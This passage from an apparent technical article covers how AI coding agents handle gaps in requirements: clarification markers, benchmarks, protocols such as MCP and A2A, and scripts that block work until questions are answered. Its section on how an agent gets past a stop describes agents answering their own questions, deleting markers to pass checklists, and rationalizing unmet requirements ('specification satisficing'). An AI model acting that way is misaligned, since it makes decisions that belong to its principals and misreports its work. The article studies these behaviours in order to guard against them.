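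This approach only requires the agent to think of the unusual reading once, whereas sampling requires it to happen to write a whole program based on that reading. It still fails if the agent never thinks of the reading. An agent that has not seen the finance policy would probably construct cases about dates and amounts, but not about approval. The paper proposes the approach but reports no experiments of its own, so it provides no evidence of how many gaps such a search would find.

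Krentsel and colleagues also argue that for software in an open, changing world, no search can prove that all the gaps are closed. People have expectations they have never put into words, they discover some of their wishes only when they see the program working, and nobody can examine every situation in advance. Krentsel and colleagues contrast such software with a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. If the only requirement is the correct sum, a specification can settle all 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, but nobody can list everything that can happen to an order.

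### Assumptions behind individual words

Singh, Suman and Patidar (2026), in *HiddenLens*, search the text itself. Their tool takes one requirement at a time, such as "Doctors can update patient records quickly", and uses BERT, an older language model, to select up to four words that seem underspecified. BERT gives weights, called attention, to the connections between words. Singh and colleagues assume that a word is vague if BERT spreads its attention evenly. They measure the spread with entropy,

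H = −Σ α log α

where α stands for the attention weights, and select the words that score more than 60% of the highest score in the sentence.

Llama 3.3 70B then generates the assumption behind each word, the risk if it is false, and a clarifying question. For "quickly", it suggested that 95% of updates should finish within 500 milliseconds, and generated a question about the hospital's threshold. The tool sorts the assumptions into six categories (performance, security, scalability, usability, reliability and domain) and offers three to five answers to each question. An analyst picks or writes an answer, and the tool inserts it into the requirement.

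Singh and colleagues tested this on about 15% of a collection of 312 requirements with 847 labelled assumptions. The scores work as in HiL-Bench, with labelled assumptions in place of planted gaps.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of vague words | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| QuARS, an older text analyser, adapted | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Llama alone, without examples | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
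| HiddenLens, without examples | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| HiddenLens, with examples | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| HiddenLens, with examples and worked reasoning | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Selecting words with BERT raises F1 by only 0.03, and adding examples and worked reasoning to the prompt raises it by another 0.14, so a team could get most of the benefit from a good prompt.

The scores are also less reliable than they look. Singh and colleagues call the labels manual in one place, but the procedure they describe sends each requirement to a language model, which returns the list of assumptions. If a model did write the labels, the test mainly measures whether two models make the same suggestions. An assumption counts as correct if its wording overlaps enough with a label (the threshold is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1). "Quickly implies a response under 2 seconds" and "quickly implies a response under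 200 milliseconds" overlap by 0.71, so they count as a match even though the time limits differ by a factor of ten.

The tool also cannot report that a requirement is complete. Its threshold for selecting a word is 60% of the highest score, so it selects at least one word from every sentence. In the refund ticket it might well select "refund", and the model could then generate a question about shipping. No word in the ticket refers to the missing cancellation period. Singh and colleagues define a hidden assumption as one that is necessary for a correct program but absent from the text, and they acknowledge that nothing in the wording signals its absence. Starting from vague words works much better for requirements with words like "quickly" and "securely" than for a ticket whose words are all plain.

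### How well models notice that something is missing

All these methods rely on a model to recognise gaps, and several benchmarks test whether it can. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses an underspecified version of the SWE-Bench Verified benchmark to test separately whether a model detects missing information, asks a targeted question, and uses the answer. These tests are separate because a model that doesn't notice a gap needs a different remedy from one that asks poor questions. Interacting with a user improved the models' performance by up to 74% over runs without interaction, which shows that missing answers, and not only a lack of coding skill, were holding the models back.

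Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, used 750 short programming problems. GPT-4o rewrote each problem in three ways, by removing the goal, removing constraints, or replacing exact terms with vague ones, which produced 2,250 tasks. Three engineers reviewed the results, and about 12% of the rewritten tasks had to go or needed correction. The agents could then question a simulated user, a script that looks for keywords in the question and returns a prepared answer. These are the results for five of the eleven agents:

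| Agent | Missing constraints raised in the first reply | Missing constraints settled by the end | Average turn in which the agent settled them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT5-Coder | 66.1% | 95.1% | 1.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 62.9% | 93.0% | 1.90 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 55.7% | 74.8% | 1.68 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.2% | 64.3% | 2.40 |
| CodeLlama-70B | 53.5% | 38.5% | 1.60 |

The average turn can mislead because it leaves out constraints that the agent never settled. CodeLlama looks quick only because it never settled most of them. Its drop from 53.5% to 38.5% is also odd, since a conversation includes the first reply. The simulated user may have failed to recognise some of CodeLlama's questions. Li and colleagues compared the keyword script with a language model's judgment and found 96.5% agreement, but the comparison covered only questions from the two best agents.

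GPT5-Coder's 95% is far above the 24% to 36% recall that newer models achieved on HiL-Bench's software tasks, but the two tests are very different. ClarEval's instructions tell agents to ask if anything is ambiguous and not to guess. Many of its gaps are also hard to miss. One task gives the agent a list of whole numbers and asks it to "process them", which no programmer could start without asking a question. HiL-Bench's tickets had to read like real ones, as the refund ticket does. Models seem to notice a request that makes no sense on its own much more often than one that makes sense but leaves something out.

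Li and colleagues also measured performance when nobody asks for clarification. GPT-4o solved 89.02% of the clarified tasks but only 8.94% of the ambiguous ones. The ambiguous tasks left out so much that a correct guess would be mostly luck, so the difference is weak evidence about tickets in which the usual guess is often right.

ClarEval contains no complete instructions, so it cannot measure false alarms. Suppose a tracker holds 100 tickets, of which 30 have a gap that matters. An agent that questions every ticket finds all 30 but also asks about the 70 that needed no question. ClarEval contains only cases like the 30, so it would not penalize this agent for questioning everything.

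*ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) has 419 ambiguous tasks built from LiveCodeBench programming problems. Annotators created the gaps only by deleting text. They wrote one key question and one correct answer for each gap and checked one another's work. Since the answers restore everything that is missing, the benchmark can test the question and the resulting code separately. Unclear terms and unspecified output formats are the most common gaps. Deleting text works well for creating missing values, but it rarely creates a contradiction between two documents, like the one between the help page and the finance policy.

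### Gaps that appear once the work has begun

In the benchmarks made from short programming problems, everything the agent needs in order to notice the gap is in the instruction. In a real project it often is not, and when Trinh and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 only the task description, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. The refund feature would reveal its gaps over several weeks:

| Stage | What the agent or program encounters | Open question |
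|---|---|---|
| Reading the ticket | The word "refund" | Does it include shipping? |
| Reading other files | A help page and a finance policy that conflict | Does finance approve large refunds? |
| Writing the code | A database with one status for the whole order | What is the status if a customer cancels one of two items? |
| Testing with the payment provider | An error because the customer has closed her account | How does she get her money? |
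| Live operation | A refund ten times larger than any before | Should a person look at it first? |

Only the first question is visible in the ticket. A thorough checklist might cover some of the others, but the question about the status arises only because this shop's database doesn't store a status for each item.

A team therefore has to let the agent add markers at any stage, and tell it when to do so. A workable rule is to add one whenever the agent needs a value or a rule that it cannot trace to the ticket, the documentation or the existing code, unless the team has delegated the choice. The marker should record where the question came up, because the person who answers it may not know the code:

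```
FR-004  Customers MUST be able to cancel single items
        [NEEDS CLARIFICATION: If a customer cancels one of two
        items, should the order appear as "open" or "cancelled"?
          id:     REF-Q4
          found:  while writing update_status(); the database
                  has only one status per order]
```

The agent may not notice that it is making a choice, so it helps to repeat the scans as the work goes on. Under the EPIC instructions, for example, the agent reads the specification, plan and tasks together, and may find a step in the plan that matches no requirement. The team can also repeat the comparison of several programs after each important answer, since a decision about single items raises new questions about shipping.

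Krentsel and colleagues suggest that software in live operation should watch for cases on which nobody has given guidance. In their example, an agent that has handled thousands of refunds below 100 dollars should pass its first four-figure refund to a person, who may realise only then that such refunds need approval. The shop could do this by recording the range of amounts that someone has already judged acceptable and holding any refund outside it. If the owner then decides that a person must approve every refund above €1,000, the specification gains a requirement that a scan of the original ticket would probably have missed.

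## Making a marker stop the work

A marker such as REF-Q4 does not stop the work by itself. An agent can write "should the order appear as open or cancelled?" into the specification and then choose "cancelled" in its code. To prevent this, the team has to work out which tasks depend on the answer and hold them back until the answer is in the specification.

### From open to closed

The marker for the cancellation period, REF-Q1, might go through these states:

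| State | What has happened | Can dependent work start? |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The agent has written the question into the specification | No |
| Assigned | The head of sales has the question and a deadline | No |
| Answered | The shop's owner has chosen 30 days from purchase | No |
| Written in | The specification gives the 30 days in place of the marker | Yes |
| Closed | Someone has checked the code and tests against the new text | It is finished |

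Work should wait until the owner's answer is in the specification, because the agent reads the specification and not her email. Otherwise, its next run will find the question still open. If a developer pastes "30 days" into the prompt instead, that run will use the right number, but later runs may not. A marker can also return to an earlier status, because if the answer is vague, the question goes back to the head of sales.

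Holding back the whole refund feature would be simple, but only half of its tasks need the cancellation period:

| Task | Needs the cancellation period? |
|---|---|
| Add the status "cancelled" to the database | No |
| Add a "Cancel" button to the order page | No |
| Send refund requests to the payment provider | No, but some amounts depend on the shipping question |
| Email the customer a confirmation | No, apart from the same amounts |
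| Work out whether a customer may still cancel | Yes |
| Test the last accepted and first refused cancellation | Yes |
| State the period on the help page | Yes |
| Switch the feature on for customers | Yes |

A developer can keep the two halves apart by putting the undecided rule in a function of its own:

```
def can_cancel(order, today):
    raise Undecided("REF-Q1: until when can a customer cancel?")
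```

The agent can now build the button, because the button only has to call `can_cancel()`. A setting for the number of days would be less safe, because the owner may decide that customers can cancel until the parcel leaves the warehouse, and the program would then need a warehouse record instead of a number. The team also has to write "waits for REF-Q1" beside each of the last four tasks, or the agent will have to work out the dependencies again on every run.

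### Spec Kit's checklist

Spec Kit puts its stop between the specification and the plan. Its early template ends with a checklist that includes an item requiring that no "needs clarification" markers remain. In notex.nvim's copy, a feature description causes an error if it is empty or if the agent cannot work out from it what the user does. Leftover markers produce only the warning "Spec has uncertainties", and the agent can still report the specification as ready for planning.

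The separate clarification command is also easy to bypass. According to a copy on skills.sh, a directory of instructions for agents, the user should complete it before planning. If she says she is skipping it, for example because she is only experimenting, the agent may continue but must warn her that the risk of rework increases. Before implementation, Spec Kit's agent counts the unticked checklist items and asks whether to proceed anyway, so the user can get past an open marker by answering "yes" once.

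A later version of the command that writes the specification allows at most three markers. It lists three conditions for using one: the choice significantly affects the feature's scope or the user's experience, it has several reasonable interpretations with different consequences, and it has no reasonable default. The wording is unclear about whether a choice must meet all three conditions or only one.

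The limit probably exists because the old instruction to mark every ambiguity produced more questions than users wanted to answer. But it also makes the checklist easier to pass. Suppose the agent notices five gaps in the refund ticket: the period, the shipping charge, the approval rule, half-shipped orders and expired cards. It marks three and guesses the other two. Once the owner answers the three questions, no markers remain and planning can begin, although the agent has made two of the shop's decisions. If the agent lists those two guesses as it should, they are at least recorded as assumptions.

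Spec-Flow, a similar set of instructions also available on skills.sh, sorts markers by priority. The agent always asks about scope, security, privacy and breaking changes, and asks about user experience and functionality if they are ambiguous. It uses defaults for performance targets, error messages and rate limits. This division seems sensible because it would leave the retry count to the agent but have it ask a person about the cancellation period. Spec-Flow's text search counts matching lines rather than markers, so two markers on one line count as one. Spec-Flow also treats more than five markers as a sign of a poor specification, which could make an agent less likely to add a sixth.

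AWS's AI-DLC, another set of instructions for coding agents, puts the questions in a separate file. Each question has lettered options, including one for an answer not listed, and a line that begins "[Answer]:". The agent has to wait until the owner has filled in these lines, and then check the answers for contradictions. A program can check for an empty answer line as easily as for a marker, and the owner doesn't have to search a long specification for her questions. The separate file doesn't help if the agent fills in the answers itself.

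### Tickets that wait

Many teams put a label such as "needs info" on a ticket with an open question, but the label stops work only if people or programs follow a rule about it. A team can also give the question its own ticket. The shop could open ticket 40, "Decide the cancellation period (REF-Q1)", assign it to the head of sales, and mark ticket 41, "Work out whether a customer may still cancel", as blocked by it. GitHub (2025) introduced such links, with up to 50 issues for each type of relationship.

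GitHub's *Creating issue dependencies* explains that the link puts a "Blocked" icon on ticket 41 so that people can spot bottlenecks. Someone in a hurry can presumably still assign the ticket to an agent. To prevent this, the team could let only a script assign tickets to agents, and have it skip any ticket blocked by an open one. The script can read the links with `gh issue view 41 --json blockedBy`, which returns them as data.

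GitHub's Copilot cloud agent starts work when someone assigns it an issue. GitHub suggests that developers may want to keep some tasks for themselves, such as those with ambiguous requirements or substantial business logic. The refund ticket has both. But this is only advice, and the steps for assigning an issue include no check for open questions.

A team that uses Copilot should settle open questions before it assigns the ticket. On assignment, Copilot receives the issue's title, description and existing comments, along with any extra instructions, but GitHub warns that it won't see comments added to the issue afterwards. If a developer assigns the refund ticket on Monday and the head of sales writes "30 days from purchase" under it on Tuesday, Copilot won't see her answer. Someone has to repeat it on the pull request, the proposed code change that Copilot opens. Copilot responds there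 only to people with write access to the repository, which the head of sales probably doesn't have. Settling questions first is harder for a team that has set Copilot to start whenever someone opens an issue, because it may begin before anyone has read the ticket.

A developer can also ask Copilot for a plan first. Copilot then waits for approval before it writes any code, according to GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026). This gives a reviewer a chance to notice "14 days" in the plan. But the developer has to remember to ask, and planning is available only on GitHub's website, according to GitHub's *Research, plan, and iterate on code changes with Copilot cloud agent*. A team that starts Copilot from Jira or Slack can't use it.

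Linear, a competing issue tracker, has a proper waiting state. Its guide for agent developers, *Developing the Agent Interaction*, lists six session states, including `active`, `awaitingInput` and `complete`. To ask a question, the agent sends an `elicitation` activity. It can attach a list of options, but Linear's *Signals* notes that the user may still reply in her own words. Her reply becomes a `prompt` activity, which an agent cannot generate, so an agent can't forge the head of sales's answer in this channel, even if it writes one into the specification.

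Linear's *Interaction Best Practices* advises agents to read these activities rather than the comments, because people can edit a comment later. A session becomes stale if the agent sends nothing for 30 minutes, but another activity revives it, so an answer that arrives the next morning can still restart the work.

Linear describes no way for an agent to restrict who may answer an ordinary question, though an agent can limit an account-linking request to a particular user. A developer could therefore answer a question meant for the head of sales. Linear also sets the session's state from the latest activity, so if an agent asks about the cancellation period and then reports another action, the session would presumably appear active again with the question unanswered.

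### What a request for input carries

Agents and tools from different makers need a common way to ask. Agent2Agent, or A2A, is an open protocol through which one agent delegates a task to another. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, counts nine task states. Four are terminal, such as completed and failed, and "input required" is one of two interrupted states. An agent that needs the cancellation period might send this:

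```
{ "statusUpdate": {
    "taskId": "refund-7",
    "contextId": "shop-3",
    "status": {
      "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED",
      "message": {
        "messageId": "m-12",
        "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
        "parts": [
          { "text": "REF-Q1: Until when can a customer cancel?" }
        ] } } } }
```

The client, the program that delegated the task, replies with a message that contains the same task ID, and the work continues. If the agent had instead guessed 14 days and reported the task as completed, the client could not reopen it. A2A's *Life of a Task* explains that any correction would have to be a new task. Asking before the task is completed therefore also keeps the question and the result in one record.

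The message text is optional, as HexDocs' *A2A.Task.Status* shows for one software library, so an agent can report that it needs input without stating what it needs. Developers also have to write the code that handles the question. Ghumare's sample client prints every state but acts only on the four terminal ones, so a developer who copied it unchanged would see "input required" but have no way to reply.

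The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, connects agents with tools and data. The tool runs on a server, and the client is the application in which the user works with the agent. A server's request for information from the user is called an elicitation. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires a message that explains why the server needs the information and, for an ordinary form, a description of the expected answer:

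```
{ "method": "elicitation/create",
  "params": {
    "mode": "form",
    "message": "REF-Q1: Until when can a customer cancel?",
    "requestedSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "days":  { "type": "integer", "minimum": 0 },
        "start": { "type": "string",
                   "enum": ["purchase", "delivery"] }
      },
      "required": ["days", "start"]
    } } }
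```

The client turns this into a form and returns one of three actions. "Accept" comes with the data, for example 30 days from purchase. "Decline" means the user explicitly refused, and "cancel" means the user dismissed the form without deciding, perhaps by pressing Escape. Only "accept" should move REF-Q1 to "answered". An agent that treats a cancelled form as permission to use 14 days has made a silent assumption.

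Forms of this kind allow only simple fields such as text, numbers and lists of options. That makes the answer easy to process, but the owner can't enter "until the parcel leaves the warehouse" in this one. She would have to decline the form or pick something she doesn't want. Defaults are also a risk, because a server can suggest a value and the protocol recommends that clients fill it in before the user sees the form. If the form opens with 14 in the box and the owner clicks "Submit" just to dismiss it, the record will show that she chose 14 days. The box should therefore start empty when the decision matters.

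Before the July 2026 version, a server that needed more input opened its own request to the client while still handling the original one, as Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests* describes. Now it returns a result listing what it still needs, and the client collects the answers and repeats the original request. If a necessary answer is missing, the server should request it again. The team can use this to hold work back. For example, if the tool that switches on live refunds requires the cancellation period as an input, refunds will stay off until the tool receives it, however many times the agent calls the tool.

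In Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, though, the client gathers the information "from the user or other sources", which could include a settings file or the agent itself. A2A has the same weakness, since the client may be another agent with no more information about the shop's policy than the one that asked.

| | The question contains | The reply contains | Who can reply |
|---|---|---|---|
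| Linear | Text, with optional choices | A choice or free text | A user; agents cannot create this type of activity |
| A2A | A state, with an optional message | A message with the same task ID | The client, which may be another agent |
| MCP | A message and a form | Accept with data, decline or cancel | The user "or other sources" |

An agent that reaches a marker can still work on tasks that don't depend on it. In the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors with agents, an agent should report `requires_action` only when its main work cannot progress without the user. It stays `running` while it has other work to do. For the refund ticket, the agent would ask about the period at once, build the four independent tasks, and only then report that it is waiting.

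### How an agent gets past a stop

The simplest failure is for the agent to answer its own question, replacing REF-Q1 with "14 days" and ticking the item on the checklist. It can also delete the marker, which lets it tick the same item and leaves even less for a reviewer to see. Spec Kit's checklist item encourages both, because it requires that no markers remain and the agent that wrote the markers also runs the checklist.

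Often no user is available to answer, for example when an agent runs overnight, and MCP servers must not assume that an answer will come. If none comes, the agent should leave the four dependent tasks undone and finish with a list of open questions, rather than treat the lack of a reply as a reason to guess.

An agent can also read an instruction, understand it and argue its way around it. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, study this in agents with clear written requirements. Their definition has three conditions:

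1. The agent considers a choice that meets a requirement, given what the task description states.
2. It commits to another choice it has considered, which does not meet the requirement on that basis.
3. It accepts the second choice, because that choice does meet the requirement under the agent's own premises.

Those premises include something that doesn't follow from the task description. In one task, an agent had to write a Python function that repairs the failed fields of a record "while preserving structured fields", meaning those already converted correctly. It first considered applying new data only to the failed fields, which would have been right. Then it decided to merge all the new data into the record, which could overwrite the structured fields. In its reasoning, it called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The code failed two of 69 tests.

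Wang and Zhang had agents report such choices on 113 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, just before they wrote any code. They sorted the reasons into four types. The last column shows, with invented examples, how each might apply to an open REF-Q1:

| Reason | Reports from GPT-5.6-Luna | Reports from DeepSeek V4 Flash | With an open marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requirement can mean something else | 36 | 77 | "The question is about the help page, so the code can use 14 days" |
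| Some cases will not arise | 22 | 95 | "Nobody cancels after two weeks" |
| A weaker version is good enough | 19 | 32 | "A comment beside the 14 will do" |
| The requirement conflicts with another | 13 | 23 | "All tests must pass, so there is no time to wait" |

GPT-5.6-Luna made such reports on 61 of the tasks and DeepSeek V4 Flash on 105. These are not failure rates, since some reports came from agents that were still unsure which choice to make. Two other AI agents did the labelling, and a researcher checked only the cases where they disagreed.

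Wang and Zhang also developed a remedy called SATISFIX. It first sends the agent a message that appears to come from the task's maintainers, who may revise the description, asking which requirements the agent has concluded it could handle differently, and why. The next messages withdraw this framing and tell the agent to list alternatives to each reported choice, check them against the description and then decide. Over four runs, GPT-5.6-Luna's average pass rate rose from 44.3% to 50.2%. Two other models gained about four and six percentage points. SATISFIX raised the cost per task with GPT-5.6-Luna from $0.64 to $0.90.

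The most useful result for gap markers comes from a smaller comparison, with a single run of each version. GPT-5.6-Luna passed 56 of the 113 tasks with the full method and 49 with no intervention. It also passed 49 when the researchers asked about its choices directly, without the maintainers' framing, and 50 when they repeated the task description and told it to look for mistakes. The differences are only a few tasks, and pass rates varied by about three points between runs, but they suggest that repeating "do not continue while a marker is open" in capitals will not achieve much. A team might do better to ask the agent which markers it thinks the specification could do without. This framing would even be true for a real specification, since its maintainers do intend to revise it.

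None of these studies tests gap markers directly. Wang and Zhang's requirements were all stated, and the gaps in HiL-Bench, *Ambig-SWE* and *ClarEval* were unmarked. A direct test would give agents the same specification with and without its gaps marked, and compare how often they guess. HiL-Bench would be a good basis for this because its annotators know where all the gaps are. Researchers could mark half of them and see whether agents ask more often there. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to expect a marker to help an agent notice a gap, but not to rely on it to make the agent stop.

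### Rules in a prompt and checks in a script

A rule in a prompt works only if the agent follows it. A script gives the same result whatever the agent has concluded, provided that the agent cannot change the script or what it reads. The shortest useful gate is a search:

```
if grep -q "\[NEEDS CLARIFICATION" specs/refunds/spec.md
then
    echo "Open questions: planning cannot start"
    exit 1
fi
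```

Even this has a hole. If someone has renamed the file, the search fails, the condition is false, and planning goes ahead. It also goes ahead if the agent has deleted the marker or replaced it with "14 days". To catch that, a script can compare the specification with the last version that a person approved:

```
import re, sys

def open_markers(path):
    pattern = r"\[NEEDS CLARIFICATION:[^\]]*id:\s*(REF-Q\d+)"
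    return set(re.findall(pattern, open(path).read()))

before  = open_markers("approved/spec.md")
after   = open_markers("proposed/spec.md")
decided = set(re.findall(r"REF-Q\d+", open("decisions.md").read()))

missing = before - after - decided
if missing:
    sys.exit("No decision recorded for " + ", ".join(sorted(missing)))
```

Suppose the agent replaces the marker for REF-Q1 with "14 days". The script reports an error because the marker is in the approved version but not the proposed one, and `decisions.md` has no entry for it. If the head of sales has recorded the owner's decision, the script allows the change. A missing file also causes an error, which blocks the change. The script cannot check that the new text matches the decision. It also recognises only numbered markers, so the team needs another check that rejects unnumbered ones.

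The agent must not be able to edit `decisions.md`, the approved specification or the script. On GitHub, a team would normally run such a check as a workflow, and the workflow files are in the same repository as the code. GitHub advises reviewers to be especially alert to changes to those files. By default, when Copilot pushes a change, GitHub doesn't run workflows until a person clicks "Approve and run workflows". The team should therefore require the check to pass before the code can be merged, so that a check that never ran doesn't count as a pass.

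A check at that point keeps the agent's guess from reaching customers, but it runs after the agent has written the code, so someone still has to undo the work. To prevent the work from starting, the program that launches the agent needs to search for open markers and pass on only the tasks that aren't waiting for an answer. Neither check detects an agent that leaves the marker in place and puts 14 in `can_cancel()` anyway. To catch that, the shop needs a test that requires the gap to stay open, like the one for the shipping charge.

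## When to ask and when to assume

A gate can hold back every task that is waiting for an answer, but a team that stopped work over every open point would deliver very little. The owner wants to choose the cancellation period, but a question about the retry count would only annoy her. When an agent notices a gap, it can make an assumption silently, make one and record it, or ask a clarifying question. One way to choose is to estimate how much trouble each option would cause on average, given how likely the guess is to be wrong, and take the option that would cause the least.

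### Two thresholds from an email program

This approach is older than coding agents. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked her, or opened her calendar and filled in an appointment.

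Horvitz gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1. If p is the probability that the user wants the appointment, the expected utility of acting is

p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, not wanted)

Asking and doing nothing have formulas of the same form, and the program picks the option with the highest value. Take these invented utilities:

| | She wants the appointment | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
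| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Asking is as good as doing nothing when p is 29%, and as good as acting when p is 86%. The program should therefore do nothing when p is below 29%, ask when it is between 29% and 86%, and act without asking when it is above 86%.

The thresholds depend on the user's situation. An unwanted appointment window is worse for someone busy with other work, so the program needs more confidence before it opens one. A user in a hurry loses more if the program fails to help, which lowers the threshold for acting. LookOut also let users set both thresholds.

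Two other features of LookOut have counterparts in coding. It showed the user its guess and let her edit it before saving, which is close to a recorded assumption. When it could not identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to her. Horvitz calls this "doing less" but doing it correctly. A coding agent does the same when it builds the "Cancel" button and leaves a stub for the period. The main difference is that LookOut could do nothing without much harm, whereas an agent with a ticket has to deliver something, so if it does not report a gap, its guess ends up in the code.

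### The refund ticket in hours

The same comparison works for the refund ticket, with costs in working hours instead of utilities. These figures are illustrative and do not come from any study:

- The agent's guess about the cancellation period is wrong with probability 0.4.
- A wrong guess costs 0.5 hours if someone catches it early and 8 hours if someone catches it late.
- Someone catches it early 20% of the time if the assumption is silent, and 80% of the time if the agent recorded it.
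- Asking costs 0.25 hours and brings a usable answer 90% of the time. Otherwise the agent records its guess.

```
Silent:    0.4 × (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 8)  =  2.60 hours
Recorded:  0.4 × (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 8)  =  0.80 hours
Asking:    0.25 + 0.1 × 0.80            =  0.33 hours
```

Writing the assumption down saves 1.8 hours on average. The agent guesses no better than before, so the whole saving comes from the reviewer reading the note. Asking saves roughly another half hour.

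With these figures, a question that takes 15 minutes is worth asking if the guess has more than a 14% chance of being wrong. If that chance is 40%, the question is worth asking even if it takes 43 minutes. But if the owner is travelling and waiting for her increases the time for asking to 2 hours, the total becomes 2.08 hours, and the agent should record its guess instead.

| Change to the example | Silent | Recorded | Asking |
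|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.60 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Waiting raises the cost of asking to 2 hours | 2.60 | 0.80 | 2.08 |
| The guess is wrong only 2% of the time | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| The reviewer catches only 40% of recorded errors early | 2.60 | 2.00 | 0.45 |
| A late error costs 1 hour instead of 8 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Recording an assumption beats making it silently in every row, partly because the calculation leaves out the time needed to write and read the note. If that takes five minutes, the advantage almost disappears in the third row, which roughly matches the retry count example. Fifty such notes would also make the reviewer less likely to spot the one about the cancellation period, and the fourth row shows how much would be lost by missing it.

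The agent can also send the question, build the feature with a provisional 14 days, and change the number when the reply comes. If the reply arrives while a correction still takes half an hour, the total is 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.08, or 0.51 hours. That is worse than an immediate answer but better than recording alone, and much better than two hours of waiting.

### Where an average misleads

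The figure of 8 hours applies only if the shop can correct the mistake, and some mistakes are permanent. If the program refunds shipping to 600 customers by mistake, the shop is unlikely to ask each of them to return €8, and a customer it wrongly turned away may never come back. If a late error is as bad as 200 hours of work, recording loses 16.2 hours on average, while asking loses 3.6 even with the two-hour wait. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 800 hours also has the same average as a certain loss of 8, but a small shop might survive only the second. For actions like these, requiring an answer makes more sense than calculating whether to ask.

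Guesses can also depend on one another. Suppose ten pieces of code each contain a guess that has a 40% chance of being wrong. If the guesses are independent, about four will be wrong, and the chance that all ten are wrong is only about 1 in 10,000. If all ten follow from the same belief that refunds include shipping, the expected number of errors is still four, but there is a 40% chance that all ten are wrong. One question would settle all ten, so the agent should count everything that depends on the answer before it decides that a question isn't worth asking.

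The 0.4 is the least reliable number in the calculation because the agent has to estimate it. An agent that puts its chance of error at 5% will calculate 0.10 hours for recording and 0.26 for asking, so it will record. If the true chance is 40%, the correct figure for recording is 0.80 hours. An agent that doesn't notice the gap in effect puts the chance at zero and makes a silent assumption, at 2.60 hours. Spec Kit's ranking by impact times uncertainty has the same weakness. A team can get a better estimate by counting how often people overturn recorded assumptions. If they overturned 12 of the last 30 about money, then 0.4 is a reasonable estimate for the next one, whatever the agent's own estimate.

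### Which missing information matters

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) measured which kinds of missing information do the most harm. They took 112 bug reports and feature requests that experts had marked as badly underspecified and sorted the missing information into six kinds. They then had GPT-5 remove selected kinds of information from 500 complete reports and ran a coding agent on 700 of the shortened versions. The agent solved 43.8% of the tasks with the full reports and 23.7% with the shortened ones.

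They used Shapley values, which come from game theory, to measure each factor's share of the effect. A factor's Shapley value is the average difference it makes across every order in which the factors could be added. Suppose an agent solves 20% of tasks with neither an error message nor a description of the expected behaviour, 35% with only the message, 25% with only the description, and 44% with both. The message adds 15 points if it comes first and 19 if it comes second, so its value is 17. The description adds 5 or 9, so its value is 7. The two values add up to the full 24-point gain.

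The first column of figures shows each kind's share of the total in the study. The other two show how GPT-5 and CLARITI divided their questions among the kinds. CLARITI is a much smaller model that the researchers trained only to write questions.

| Missing information | Share of importance | GPT-5's questions | CLARITI's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error messages and symptoms | 34.0% | 10.2% | 26.4% |
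| How to implement the change | 18.4% | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Software versions and settings | 16.3% | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| Steps to reproduce the problem | 14.3% | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| Expected behaviour | 10.5% | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| Outside references | 6.5% | 2.2% | 5.5% |

Vijayvargiya and colleagues treat this ranking as a trend because the confidence intervals overlap. They also argue that people most often leave out the expected behaviour, which matters less than error messages. In their text, 65% of reports lack the expected behaviour and 33% lack error information, but their table of categories reverses these figures. If the table is right, the most common omission is also the most harmful, and an agent would lose little by asking about whatever people usually leave out.

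The ranking probably doesn't apply to the refund ticket. An error message is a fact that an agent can often obtain by running the program. The ticket describes a new feature, so there is no error to report, and all three of its gaps concern expected behaviour, which only the owner can settle.

### Questions that people can answer

Even a question about something important is useless if the person doesn't know the answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the shortened report lacked the answer and the full report contained it. Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see or copy, a precise value, a small amount of material, or an action the user could carry out. They give "Share the stack trace" as a good example and "What is the middleware execution order?" as a bad one. For the shop's owner, "Should this customer get her €8 back?" is a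 better question than "Which amount should `refund_amount` return?"

The researchers trained CLARITI to avoid questions that the report already answered, to avoid generic ones, to ask what people could answer, and to favour the important kinds of information. A separate agent did the coding, and GPT-5 played the user. These are the results on 250 tasks:

| Who writes the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
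|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | none |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the report is complete | 41.6% | none |

CLARITI succeeded on only three more tasks than GPT-5, so the useful result is that it did about as well with 41% fewer questions. Asking more questions did not reliably help. As the number of questions rose, the success rate levelled off and users could answer a smaller share of them.

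That share was low to begin with. CLARITI scored 0.37 out of 1 for answerability and GPT-5 scored about the same, so the 90% in the refund example may be optimistic. At 37%, asking takes 0.25 + 0.63 × 0.80, or 0.75 hours, barely less than recording. But a real user, unlike the simulated one, may know things that are not in the report.

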